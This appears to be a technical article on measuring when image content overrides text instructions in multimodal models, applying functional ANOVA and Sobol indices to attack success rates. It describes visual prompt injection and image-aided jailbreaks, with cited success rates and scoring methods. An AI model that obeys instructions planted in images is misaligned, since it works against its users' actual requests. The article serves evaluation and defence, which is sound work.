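# Measuring when image content overrides text instructions in multimodal models with interaction-effect decomposition

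## How images can change what a model does, and how failures are scored

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and responds with text or actions, such as clicking a button or calling another program. People use these models to read scanned documents, answer questions about medical images and operate a computer from screenshots. Normally the person states the task in words and the image is material to work on. An override occurs when something in the image steers the model against its text instruction. To find out whether the image, the text or the combination caused a failure, testers need to know how a model processes images and how to score the results.

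### From pixels and words to one sequence

Most current models consist of a vision encoder, a small connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The connector converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for words, and often merges neighbouring ones. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then uses averaging to reduce their vectors to 256, called vision tokens. For text, software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector in a table. The vision tokens and text tokens then go into the language model as one sequence.

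From there the model does what any language model does and predicts the next token, over and over. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, give a formula for the probability of the output token $y_i$, which in shortened notation is

$$P(y_i \mid V, X, Y_{<i}),$$

where $V$ is the run of vision tokens, $X$ is the run of prompt tokens and $Y_{<i}$ is what the model has written so far. Image and prompt stand on the same side of the bar. Nothing in the formula marks $X$ as commands and $V$ as data.

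Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this observation into a theorem. Take a vector from inside the model and try to guess whether it came from a trusted instruction or from untrusted content. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser errs with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

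where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when the two kinds of vector never coincide and 0 when their distributions are identical. Perfect sorting therefore requires no overlap at all. For the raw vectors of words there is always overlap, because "write" has the same vector in a user's command as in a stranger's document. For vectors deeper in the model, the three authors assume the overlap and do not prove it.

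Their proof concerns text, but vision tokens come from a separate encoder, so a model may well be able to tell pixels from typed words. Some designs build in this difference, such as the model that Shapourian and colleagues describe, which uses extra weights for vision tokens only. But those weights are there to improve perception, and knowing that a token came from an image is not enough to decide whether to obey it. A user may photograph her own handwritten question, and an attacker's words may arrive as ordinary text in an email. Labels and separators in the prompt help somewhat, though *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they create no hard security boundary.

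Inside the language model, a step called attention updates each position in the sequence by adding up weighted contributions from other positions. Pant and colleagues write this sum as a trusted part plus an untrusted part. This split doesn't isolate the image's share of the answer, because the weights depend on what else is in the sequence and many later layers transform the sum before the model answers. The image's contribution therefore depends on the text that accompanies it.

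Training partly determines whether a model follows typed instructions or instructions in an image when the two conflict. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two harmless but conflicting instructions, one typed and one written in an image. One said to reply HELLO and the other to reply GOODBYE. When only one instruction was present, the models followed it nearly every time, whether it was typed or in the image. When both were present, every model favored the typed instruction, by factors ranging from 2 to 300. The researchers attribute this to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches models to follow instructions, because developers do it almost entirely with text. Further training can change the preference. When the same researchers fine-tuned three models on harmless instructions written in images, all three became more likely to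 obey injected ones.

### Three different failures

In visual prompt injection, the clearest kind of override, someone places instructions inside an image and the model treats them as commands instead of data. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) give a mild example in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*. The user asks what colour the ribbon in a picture is, but the picture contains a written instruction to describe the chair, and the model describes the chair.

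A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training should make it refuse. The user wants that help, and an image can be the part of the input that gets the model to provide it. Song lyrics are a harmless example. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, prohibits them from reproducing the lyrics of songs still under copyright. Suppose a model refuses a typed request for such lyrics but supplies them when the user attaches a photo of a karaoke screen. The photo need not contain any instruction to make the typed request more likely to succeed.

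The remaining failure occurs when an image and a question are each harmless but call for a harmful answer when combined, even with no planted instruction. Suppose a user sends a photo of a dog sitting beside a bar of chocolate and asks, "How much of this can he have?" Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, so answering with a portion size would do harm. A filter that inspected only the text or only the image would let the request through.

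Researchers tend to treat the first two failures separately. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, sort 65 studies by the attacker's goal, and count 21 that target safety training and 14 that target control over the model's behaviour. Images can have opposite effects in the two cases. A model is usually less likely to follow an instruction when it appears in an image instead of text, but it may comply with a harmful request in visual form that it would refuse as text. Zhang and colleagues reconcile these findings by treating obedience and refusal as distinct behaviours that are both weaker when the content arrives as an image. A single measure of "how much images matter" would not distinguish between the two.

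### What counts as a violation

To call an answer a failure, a tester needs a rule for what the model should have done. OpenAI provides one for instructions inside images. It ranks sources of instructions by authority, from highest to lowest: its own fixed rules, its system messages, the developer who builds an application, the user, and a set of overridable guidelines. Tool output, quoted text, file attachments and multimodal data such as images rank below all of these and have "no authority". A model should treat any instruction in them as information rather than a command. This rule describes intended behavior, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow the document that contains it.

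The rule has an exception when a user or developer delegates authority to an image. Obeying a note in a photo is correct if the user writes "do what the note in this photo says", but it is an override if the user writes "describe this photo". The image and the answer may be identical in both cases, so scoring has to take the instruction into account.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion by different reasoning. It distinguishes the parties whose instructions count (Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users) from conversational inputs, which are tool results, documents, search results and "other content". It treats instructions within those inputs as information "rather than … commands that must be heeded". The passage does not name images, though "other content" would naturally include them. In its example, a user shares an email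 that contains instructions, and Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not carry them out. By that standard, a model behaves well if it answers the ribbon question and mentions that the picture also contains a strange request. A scoring rule that searched for any trace of the injected text would wrongly mark this response as a failure.

Neither rule about embedded instructions covers the karaoke photo or the dog. In both cases, the violation is in the content of the answer, regardless of any instructions in the image.

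### Turning answers into numbers

Failures are usually scored by attack success rate. A person or program reads the model's answer to each test input and labels it 1 if it shows the harmful or injected behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is the average of these labels, which Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, define as successes divided by attempts. They ran each image five times per configuration because a model can give different answers to the same input.

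A fixed rule can label responses when the behaviour is easy to recognise. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an attack counts as successful if the model issues a working call to a particular software function, whatever details it fills in. Free-form answers usually go to a judge model, another language model that reads the answer and assigns the label. Kimura and colleagues had GPT-4 sort answers into four classes: the model did only the user's task, only the injected task, both, or neither. A second judge then checked whether the answer to the injected task was correct. Of 500 test cases with OpenAI's GPT-4V, 85 fell into the "only the injected task" class and 79 of those were correct, for a success rate of 15.8% (79 of 500).

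*Erase the Injected Region* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model follows the injected instruction even partially. An answer that attempts both tasks therefore counts as a successful attack, whereas Kimura's team would count it as a failed one. Because the same answers can produce different success rates, studies with different scoring rules should not be ranked together by those rates.

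Judges also make mistakes. When one author labelled a sample by hand, the first judge agreed with him on 88.2% of answers and the second on only 69%. Even the first judge's error rate of nearly 12% is high when the class of interest holds 17% of the answers from the most affected model and less than 1% from the least affected, although the errors may not fall mainly in that class. Uneven errors are a bigger problem for separating the effects of text and image, because if a judge scores certain pairings of the two more harshly, its bias will look like the model's behaviour.

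A tester with access to the model's probabilities can use them instead of labels. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the last step before each output token gives a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. In the HELLO and GOODBYE test, the tester could read the probability that the answer begins with GOODBYE. Suppose an image raises it from 0.02 to 0.30. If the model always outputs the most probable token and HELLO stays ahead, the label is 0 both times, so the success rate does not change even though the image had an effect. This method works best for short answers. A harmful answer can be worded in countless ways, and the probability of one wording is a poor guide to the total probability of a harmful answer, so for long answers testers generally go back to sampling answers and judging them.

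Any of these numbers can serve as the outcome score, the quantity whose variation we want to explain. For a text $t$ and an image $v$, the score $f(t, v)$ could be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer or breaks the user's instruction. But a user can delegate authority to an image, so what counts as breaking the user's instruction depends on the text. Some of the apparent interaction between text and image would then come from the scoring rule. Whether the model followed the instruction in the image is a safer score when the prompts differ in what they permit, because it means the same thing for every prompt.

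### What a success rate leaves out

An attack success rate averages $f$ over the pairs a tester chose to run, and most tests include only pairs meant to make the model fail. The following example uses three invented models and four conditions. "Plain" means an ordinary prompt or photo, and "test" means one suspected of causing failures.

| Share of failures | Plain text, plain image | Test text, plain image | Plain text, test image | Test text, test image |
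|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Model B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Testing only the last column would give all three models the same 40%. But A's failures don't depend on the image, the image alone is enough to make B fail, and C fails only when both inputs are present. Better refusal of typed requests would therefore help A but not B. A filter that checks one input at a time couldn't protect C without also blocking inputs that are harmless by themselves.

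Published tests often use only one text condition. Nagaraja and colleagues sent each image with no accompanying text, so their success rates don't measure how a user's prompt would have changed the outcome. Kimura and colleagues tested one change to the text. Adding a line that told GPT-4V to ignore instructions in the image cut the success rate from 15.8% to 1.8%. The injected instruction's effect evidently depended on the words around it, which is a reason to doubt that an image's effect is fixed.

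Functional ANOVA, a statistical method that splits a function of several inputs into separate and joint parts, can measure this dependence. Over a given set of prompts and images, it estimates how much of the variation in a model's outcome score comes from the text alone, how much from the image alone, and how much from the two together.

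## Splitting a model's output into text, image and interaction parts

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) began with a 1923 study by Fisher and Mackenzie of how different potato varieties responded to manure. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) explains their method with invented yields for three fertilisers and four varieties. The average yield is 123 kg. The third fertiliser's average across the varieties is 19.4 kg above this, and the third variety's average across the fertilisers is 17.6 kg below it. Adding these effects to the overall average predicts 124.8 kg for the third variety grown with the third fertiliser, but the yield in the example is 111.9 kg. The shortfall of 12.9 kg is an interaction, meaning that this variety gains less from this fertiliser than the others do.

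With prompts in place of fertilisers and images in place of varieties, the outcome score $f(t,v)$ splits in the same way.

### The four parts

The tester first chooses a set of prompts and a set of images and gives each one a weight, which is the probability of drawing it. The two draws are independent, so any prompt can meet any image, including pairs that would never occur in ordinary use. The score of each pair is then a sum of four parts:

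$$f(t,v) = \mu + f_T(t) + f_V(v) + f_{TV}(t,v).$$

Each part comes from averages of the score. Write $\mathbb{E}_v$ for the average over images with the text held fixed, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ for the average over texts with the image held fixed. Then

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{t,v}[f(t,v)],$$
$$f_T(t) = \mathbb{E}_v[f(t,v)] - \mu, \qquad f_V(v) = \mathbb{E}_t[f(t,v)] - \mu,$$
$$f_{TV}(t,v) = f(t,v) - \mathbb{E}_v[f(t,v)] - \mathbb{E}_t[f(t,v)] + \mu.$$

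The main effect of the text, $f_T$, is how far a given prompt moves the score from its overall mean $\mu$, averaged over all the images. The main effect of the image, $f_V$, is how far a given image moves the score from $\mu$, averaged over all the prompts. The interaction $f_{TV}$ is what remains of the score after subtracting $\mu$ and both main effects. The last formula adds $\mu$ back because both averages contain it, so subtracting them removes it twice. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives a formula for any number of inputs, which alternately adds and subtracts such averages.

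The words of a prompt can be treated as one group of variables and the pixels of an image as another, because *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) defines the measures used below for groups of variables as well as for single ones. With this grouping, "interaction" refers only to effects that depend on the pairing of text and image. Letters in a picture form an instruction only in combination, but they combine within the image, so the average effect of that combination is part of the image's main effect.

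Several people developed the method over some eighty years. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) credits Wassily Hoeffding with extending ANOVA from tables to functions. Hoeffding did this in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948), a paper on a family of statistical averages. Ilya Sobol' obtained the same decomposition in 1969 by assembling the parts from simple building blocks, rather than breaking a function into parts as Hoeffding had. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), Sobol' then proposed an algorithm for estimating how sensitive a function is to any group of its inputs. In 2004 Giles Hooker applied the decomposition to machine learning, to measure what a black-box function loses without some of its interactions.

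### From parts to shares

The formulas make every part average to zero over each of its own inputs. For the main effects this is immediate, because each is an average minus the overall mean. For the interaction, averaging over images with the text fixed gives

$$\mathbb{E}_v[f_{TV}(t,v)] = \mathbb{E}_v[f(t,v)] - \mathbb{E}_v[f(t,v)] - \mu + \mu = 0,$$

and averaging over texts gives zero in the same way.

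It follows that the parts are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them averages to zero. For the two main effects, independence lets us average the factors separately:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_T(t)\,f_V(v)] = \mathbb{E}[f_T(t)]\;\mathbb{E}[f_V(v)] = 0.$$

For a main effect and the interaction, we average over images first:

$$\mathbb{E}[f_T(t)\,f_{TV}(t,v)] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[f_T(t)\;\mathbb{E}_v[f_{TV}(t,v)]\big] = 0.$$

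Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Squaring $f_T + f_V + f_{TV}$ produces three squares and three cross-products, and the cross-products all average to zero. That leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}(f_T) + \mathrm{Var}(f_V) + \mathrm{Var}(f_{TV}).$$

Dividing each term on the right by $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ gives the Sobol indices $S_T$, $S_V$ and $S_{TV}$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The first two are first-order indices, and $S_{TV}$ is the interaction share.

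An input with a low first-order index can still matter through its interactions with other inputs. Sobol′ gives the example of a process that depends on the amounts of two chemical elements. Each amount may have a small index while their interaction has a large one, which suggests that the process depends on compounds containing both elements. The dog and the bar of chocolate are a similar case, since the question and the photo may each do little harm when paired with something else.

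The total index covers this possibility by adding the interaction to the main effect:

$$S_T^{\mathrm{tot}} = S_T + S_{TV} = 1 - S_V.$$

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) used first-order and total Sobol indices to find which regions of a picture drive an image classifier in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. They describe an input's total index as the variance that would remain, on average, if every other input were fixed. For text, this means fixing an image, measuring how much the score varies across prompts, and averaging over images. A large gap between an input's total and first-order indices indicates that its effect depends on the other inputs.

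In his slides, Owen interprets the total index as the most "damage" an adversary could do by controlling an input. Damage here means variance, so a fall in the score counts as much as a rise. An attacker who can choose the single worst image will do more harm than one who draws images at random.

### A worked example

In this example, an invented model receives text and an image, each either plain or adversarial (chosen to make the model fail). This gives four equally weighted conditions. The outcome score is the probability of a harmful answer.

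| Probability of harm | Plain image | Adversarial image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial text | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

The overall mean is 0.28. Adversarial text averages 0.45, which is 0.17 above the mean, and plain text is 0.17 below it. For images the distance is 0.22 either way. Subtracting the mean and both main effects from each score leaves the interaction:

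| Text | Image | Score | Mean | Text part | Image part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.17 | −0.22 | +0.13 |
| Adversarial | Plain | 0.10 | 0.28 | +0.17 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Plain | Adversarial | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.17 | +0.22 | −0.13 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.80 | 0.28 | +0.17 | +0.22 | +0.13 |

Each part has the same size in every row, so its variance is that size squared, which gives $0.17^2 = 0.0289$ for the text, $0.22^2 = 0.0484$ for the image and $0.13^2 = 0.0169$ for the interaction. These add up to 0.0942, the variance of the four scores. The text accounts for about 31% of that variance, the image for 51% and the interaction for 18%.

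The total indices are 49% for text and 69% for the image. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. If a tester needs one figure per input, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, assigns half the interaction to each input, giving 40% for text and 60% for the image. But these figures don't show the size of the interaction, so they are unsuitable when the goal is to measure it.

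An interaction share of 18% may seem low for a model that does much worse when both inputs are adversarial. Compared with the plain pair, adversarial text alone adds 0.08 to the score and an adversarial image alone adds 0.18. If these effects simply added, the joint score would be 0.28, but it is 0.80. The extra 0.52 is the second difference, which is the score with both inputs changed, minus the two scores with one input changed, plus the score with neither changed.

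Both descriptions fit the table exactly, but they assign the 0.52 differently. Adversarial text raises the score by 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 with a plain image and by 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 with an adversarial one. The main effect of text is the average of these two increases, 0.34, which is the distance between −0.17 and +0.17. The main effects therefore include some of the harm that occurs only when both inputs are adversarial.

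*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows that one can move effects between the main-effect and interaction terms without changing any prediction, so the same function can appear to have quite different interactions. The paper argues for functional ANOVA because it picks one split by making the variance of the interaction as small as possible. Measuring from the plain pair does not guarantee this. The variances of its three terms add up to 0.0604 instead of 0.0942 because the terms overlap.

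Model C from the previous section fails 40% of the time when both inputs are suspect and never otherwise. With equal weights, its text, image and interaction shares are one third each. A model can therefore have an interaction share well below 100% even when all its failures require both inputs.

The interaction share also depends on how the inputs are weighted. Suppose adversarial texts and adversarial images each occur with probability $p$, independently. For Model C the interaction share is then $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which is 33% at $p = 0.5$ and 82% at $p = 0.1$. In the worked example it rises from 18% to 25% over the same range, then falls to 6% at $p = 0.01$, when both inputs are adversarial only once in 10,000 draws. Lengerich and colleagues also found that the choice of weights could change the effects dramatically, and they recommend using the true distribution of the data. Attacks may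 have no stable distribution, since attackers choose their inputs. Equal weights are a reasonable convention for a designed test, but the resulting shares describe that test, not how often failures occur in use.

### EMAP: removing the interaction from a classifier

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, were the first to apply this kind of projection to models of text and images. They wanted to know whether classifiers that could combine the two benefited from doing so. Researchers usually compared a flexible model with a simpler one and credited any improvement to interaction, but a flexible model may also be better at using text alone or images alone.

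Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), takes one trained model and removes the interaction from its predictions. Given $N$ text-image pairs, it runs the model on all $N^2$ combinations. It then replaces the score of each original pair with

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i) - \hat\mu,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the mean of all $N^2$ scores. This is the mean plus the two main effects. If the new predictions are as accurate as the old ones, the interaction wasn't helping on those examples.

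No other additive function, meaning a function of the text plus a function of the image, comes closer to the model's scores in squared error over all the combinations. Orthogonality gives a short proof. The interaction is orthogonal to anything that depends on only one input, so for any additive function $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(f_{TV}) + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f-g)^2].$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $g$, and the second is zero only when $g = \hat f$, so the smallest possible error is the variance of the interaction. Divided by the total variance, this error equals the interaction share. This result is a special case of a theorem that Sobol′ proved for functions of many variables. In the worked example, even the best additive approximation misses 18% of the variance. Hessel and Lee use calculus to prove the result for a finite dataset. Adding a constant to the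 text term and subtracting it from the image term doesn't change their sum, so the sum is unique but the individual terms are not.

A small example in their paper shows the steps. The scores are logits, raw numbers that the model converts to probabilities, and a positive logit means "yes":

| Logit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
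| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The original pairs lie on the diagonal. For the first, the row average is −0.4, the column average is 0.2 and the overall mean is 0.6, so the new score is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The other two become 2.1 and 0.5. All three keep their signs, so the model gives the same answers as before. We can also use the nine numbers to compute the Sobol indices, which Hessel and Lee do not report. The interaction share is 34%, so a substantial interaction can make no difference to a model's accuracy.

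### What EMAP found in 2020

Hessel and Lee first checked their method on synthetic data that require interaction. Each example has two random vectors, one standing in for text and one for an image, and the task is to say whether their dot product is positive. Neither vector alone predicts the answer. A neural network got 99.0% right, and removing the interaction cut this to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

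They then tested LXMERT, a 14-layer model that answers questions about photos by choosing from a fixed list. They used VQA2, a dataset that pairs the same question with different images so that the question alone doesn't give the answer away. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% when only the separate contributions of text and image were kept. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4%, so those contributions still helped.

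The surprising results came from seven tasks built on social media posts, which nobody had balanced to require interaction. The table gives the best interactive model for each task. AUC and F1 are more informative than accuracy when some classes are much larger than others.

| Task | Measure | Full model | Interaction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of an Instagram post | AUC | 91.3 | 91.1 |
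| Image-caption relation on Instagram, first labelling | AUC | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Image-caption relation on Instagram, second labelling | AUC | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Image-text relation on Twitter | F1 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Popularity of a Reddit post | Accuracy | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter sentiment, smaller dataset | AUC | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter sentiment, larger dataset | Accuracy | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Removing the interaction barely lowered performance on six of the seven tasks. On those six, the predictions with and without the interaction also agreed on the most likely label for more than 95% of examples. Comparing an interactive model with an additive one can mislead about whether interaction helps. On the larger sentiment dataset, the best interactive model scored 80.9% and a purely additive one 76.1%, but the interactive model kept nearly all of its lead with its interaction removed, so the lead must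 have come from something else.

Hessel and Lee suggest that such tasks may still need interaction, but that models may need far more data to learn it, or may first need to get better at processing text and images separately. They also caution that EMAP describes a particular model on a particular dataset. These results are dated. The models were small classifiers with fixed sets of answers, so the figures don't show how much a current multimodal model relies on interaction.

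### From accuracy to failures

EMAP measures whether the interaction between text and image improves a model's accuracy. Removing that interaction can leave accuracy unchanged even when the interaction causes dangerous failures, which are what a safety audit is meant to find.

In the worked example, suppose we label a condition "harmful" when the probability of harm exceeds 0.5. Only the doubly adversarial condition qualifies, at 0.80. The additive approximation gives 0.67 for that condition and −0.11, 0.23 and 0.33 for the others, so every label stays the same. Judged by labels, the interaction contributes nothing, although it accounts for 0.13 of the probability of harm in the worst condition. (The impossible value of −0.11 is a side effect of adding on the probability scale. Splitting the log-odds instead avoids it, and gives different shares.)

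Hessel and Lee point out that an additive score can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes/no functions of one yes/no text feature and one yes/no image feature. The exceptions are "exactly one of the two" and its opposite. Model C's pattern, "both at once", is among the 14, so its result does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. But with three text features and three image features, none of the more than 5 million random functions they sampled had an exact additive fit.

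Accuracy also averages over the pairs in a dataset, where a dangerous combination may be rare or absent. If one pair in a thousand triggers a harmful answer, fixing it improves accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even though an attacker who knows the pair can use it every time.

An audit should therefore decompose the failure itself, much as engineers who study floods and structural collapse already do. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes target sensitivity analysis, which replaces a system's output with a variable that is 1 when the output crosses a critical threshold and 0 otherwise. The indices then measure what drives the failure and ignore variation within the safe range. For a multimodal model, the corresponding quantity is the probability of a harmful answer.

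Even with the right outcome score, the interaction share has no sign. Compare Model C with an invented Model D, which fails 40% of the time when the text, the image or both are suspect. With equal weights, all the shares of both models are one third. Lengerich and colleagues explain that "and" and "or" contain the same interaction, "exactly one of the two", and differ only in how the main effects combine with it. But the models differ in safety, since a suspect image with plain text is harmless to C but makes D fail 40% of the time. The signed interaction when both inputs are suspect distinguishes them. It is +0.10 for C, which fails more often there than the main effects predict, and −0.10 for D, which fails less often. An audit that reports shares should also give these signed values.

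### The same split for one example

Those signed values belong to individual pairs, and a tester can look for what in a particular image or prompt produced them. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) does this for classifiers. It divides the model's logit for one answer to one image-question pair into an additive part and an interaction, using the same averages as EMAP. It then explains each part with LIME, which randomly alters pieces of an input and fits a linear model to find which pieces matter.

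In one example, LXMERT is asked what a table is made of and answers "glass". The photo also contains a glass bottle and a wine glass. The explanation of the additive part highlights all the glass objects, while the explanation of the interaction highlights only the table. This is good evidence that the model connected the question to the right object. LIME alone highlighted both the bottle and the table, so it could not provide this evidence.

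To test the separation, Lyu and colleagues kept the image and changed the question. On VQA 2.0, the image explanation from the additive part barely changed, with an average cosine distance of 0.001 (0 means the same pattern of weights), while the explanation from the interaction changed by 0.808. The near-zero value mostly confirms that the calculation works, because the image's main effect by definition cannot depend on the question. A study with five annotators is better evidence of whether the explanations are useful. For each of 52 examples, they judged whether the text, the image, the interaction or a mixture was behind the model's answer. With DIME, their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5, and their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

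The explanation of one text-image pair still depends on other examples, because the averages come from a sample of texts and images. A different sample may give a different interaction for the same pair. DIME also needs a continuous score. When Lyu and colleagues tried it on a model that returned only its chosen answer, small changes to the input usually left the answer unchanged, and the method often produced no meaningful explanation. A tester who sees only a multimodal model's final answers has the same problem and must first run each pair many times to estimate the probability of failure.

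## Which part an override falls into

Which part of the decomposition an override falls into depends on the outcome score, the mix of inputs in the test and the scale of the score. An override is a behaviour, whereas an interaction is a pattern in a table of scores, so either can occur without the other. An image that overrides every prompt produces no interaction, while a model that answers every question correctly can produce only an interaction.

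### One override, two scores

In this hypothetical example, a model always obeys an instruction to describe the chair when it is written in the picture. The test pairs each of two prompts, one asking for the colour of the ribbon and the other for the number of cups, with a clean version of the picture and a version containing the instruction. All four pairs have equal weight.

| Prompt | Picture | The model's answer | Score 1: broke the user's instruction | Score 2: gave the ribbon's colour |
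|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | Clean | The ribbon's colour | 0 | 1 |
| Cups | Clean | The number of cups | 0 | 0 |
| Ribbon | Injected | A description of the chair | 1 | 0 |
| Cups | Injected | A description of the chair | 1 | 0 |

Score 1 depends only on the image. Its mean is 0.5 and the image part has magnitude 0.5 everywhere, so the image's main effect accounts for all of the variance (0.25) and the interaction is zero.

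Score 2 has a mean of 0.25. It averages 0.5 for the ribbon prompt and 0 for the cups prompt, so the text part is 0.25 in size. The image part and the remainder, which is the interaction, are also 0.25 in size. Each part has a variance of 0.0625, one third of the total of 0.1875.

The model behaved identically in both columns. Score 2 shows an interaction because naming the ribbon's colour requires both the right question and a clean picture, which is ordinary question answering. A simpler example is a model that correctly answers both "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?" about a photo of a dog and a photo of a cat. If yes scores 1 and no scores 0, every row and column averages 0.5 and the interaction share is 100%, even though every answer is correct.

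Score 1 also splits into thirds if the cups prompt delegates authority to the picture ("If there is a note in this picture, do what it says"). The image share stays at 100% under the score recommended earlier for such prompts, which records whether the model followed the written instruction. A tester therefore has to choose the outcome score before running the test, because choosing it afterwards can move an override from one part to another.

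A zero interaction share is not reassuring either, because in the example it means that the user cannot avoid the override by asking something else. The shares also do not measure how often the override happens. If the injected picture worked in only 2% of runs for each prompt, the image share for the probability of an override would still be 100%.

### The mix of inputs

Now consider harm that does need both inputs. A fraction $p$ of the prompts have some feature, a fraction $q$ of the images have another, and the model gives a harmful answer exactly when both are present. The mean score is $pq$ and the variance is $pq(1-pq)$. The three parts have variances

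$$\mathrm{Var}(f_T)=q^2p(1-p),\quad \mathrm{Var}(f_V)=p^2q(1-q),\quad \mathrm{Var}(f_{TV})=p(1-p)\,q(1-q).$$

Dividing by the total gives

$$S_T=\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq},\qquad S_V=\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq},\qquad S_{TV}=\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

If the model fails only some fixed fraction of the time when both features are present, as Model C does, the shares of the failure probability stay the same, because the constant multiplies every part equally. The mix matters a great deal, however:

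| Prompts with the feature | Images with the feature | Text share | Image share | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

All five rows describe the same model. In the fourth row, text and image play identical roles in causing the harm, but the image's main effect is 99 times the text's because the image feature is rarer. Swapping the two frequencies would make the text's main effect the larger one.

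The last row resembles many attack tests, in which every prompt is harmful. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) tested five multimodal models on 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests. On most of the models, requests rarely succeeded alone or with an unrelated image, and attack images raised the success rate substantially. This is good evidence that the image matters when the request is harmful. But without harmless prompts, the test can't distinguish an image that causes harm by itself from one that does so only with a harmful request. In both cases, the design would assign the attack image's contribution to the main effect.

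Sobol indices in general depend on the mix of inputs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, note that analysts usually have limited knowledge of how their inputs are distributed. Their method finds the small change in the distribution that would alter a total index most, then recomputes the index by reweighting existing scores, without new runs of the model. With a completed factorial design, which runs every combination of the chosen texts and images, a tester can more simply recalculate the shares under several plausible mixes. A conclusion that holds under only one of these mixes reflects the makeup of the test rather than the model's general behavior.

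### Why rare failures look like interactions

The 98% in the table is due as much to the rarity of the features as to how the model combines its inputs. When 1% of prompts and 1% of images have the relevant feature, one pair in 10,000 fails. Learning that a prompt has its feature raises the chance of failure from 0.01% to only 1%, so most of the uncertainty remains until we also know the image.

The same thing happens when the underlying mechanism is purely additive. Suppose each prompt and each image has a strength from 1 to 10, all equally common, and the model gives a harmful answer when the two strengths add up to at least some threshold. With a threshold of 11, 55% of pairs produce a harmful answer and the interaction share is 33%. If the threshold rises to 20 and the model still adds the strengths in the same way, only the strongest prompt paired with the strongest image produces a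 harmful answer, and the share is 82%.

Engineers who study structural failure have seen this effect repeatedly. Il Idrissi and colleagues took the sum of three independent Gaussian variables, which has no interaction, and replaced it with a yes/no variable for whether the sum crossed a threshold. As the probability of crossing approached 0 or 1, a large interaction among the three inputs appeared. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) analyzes a weighted sum that crosses its threshold about 1.4% of the time. One input contributes 68% of the sum's variance but by itself explains only 25% of the variance in whether the sum crosses the threshold.

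Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, examine a system that fails only if both of its components fail, which makes it closer to a jailbreak that needs both inputs. As they changed the components to make joint failure rarer, the total index of one input rose close to 1, while its first-order index rose at first and then fell to about zero. They also cite their earlier result that, for single components, first-order indices fall and total indices rise as failure becomes less likely.

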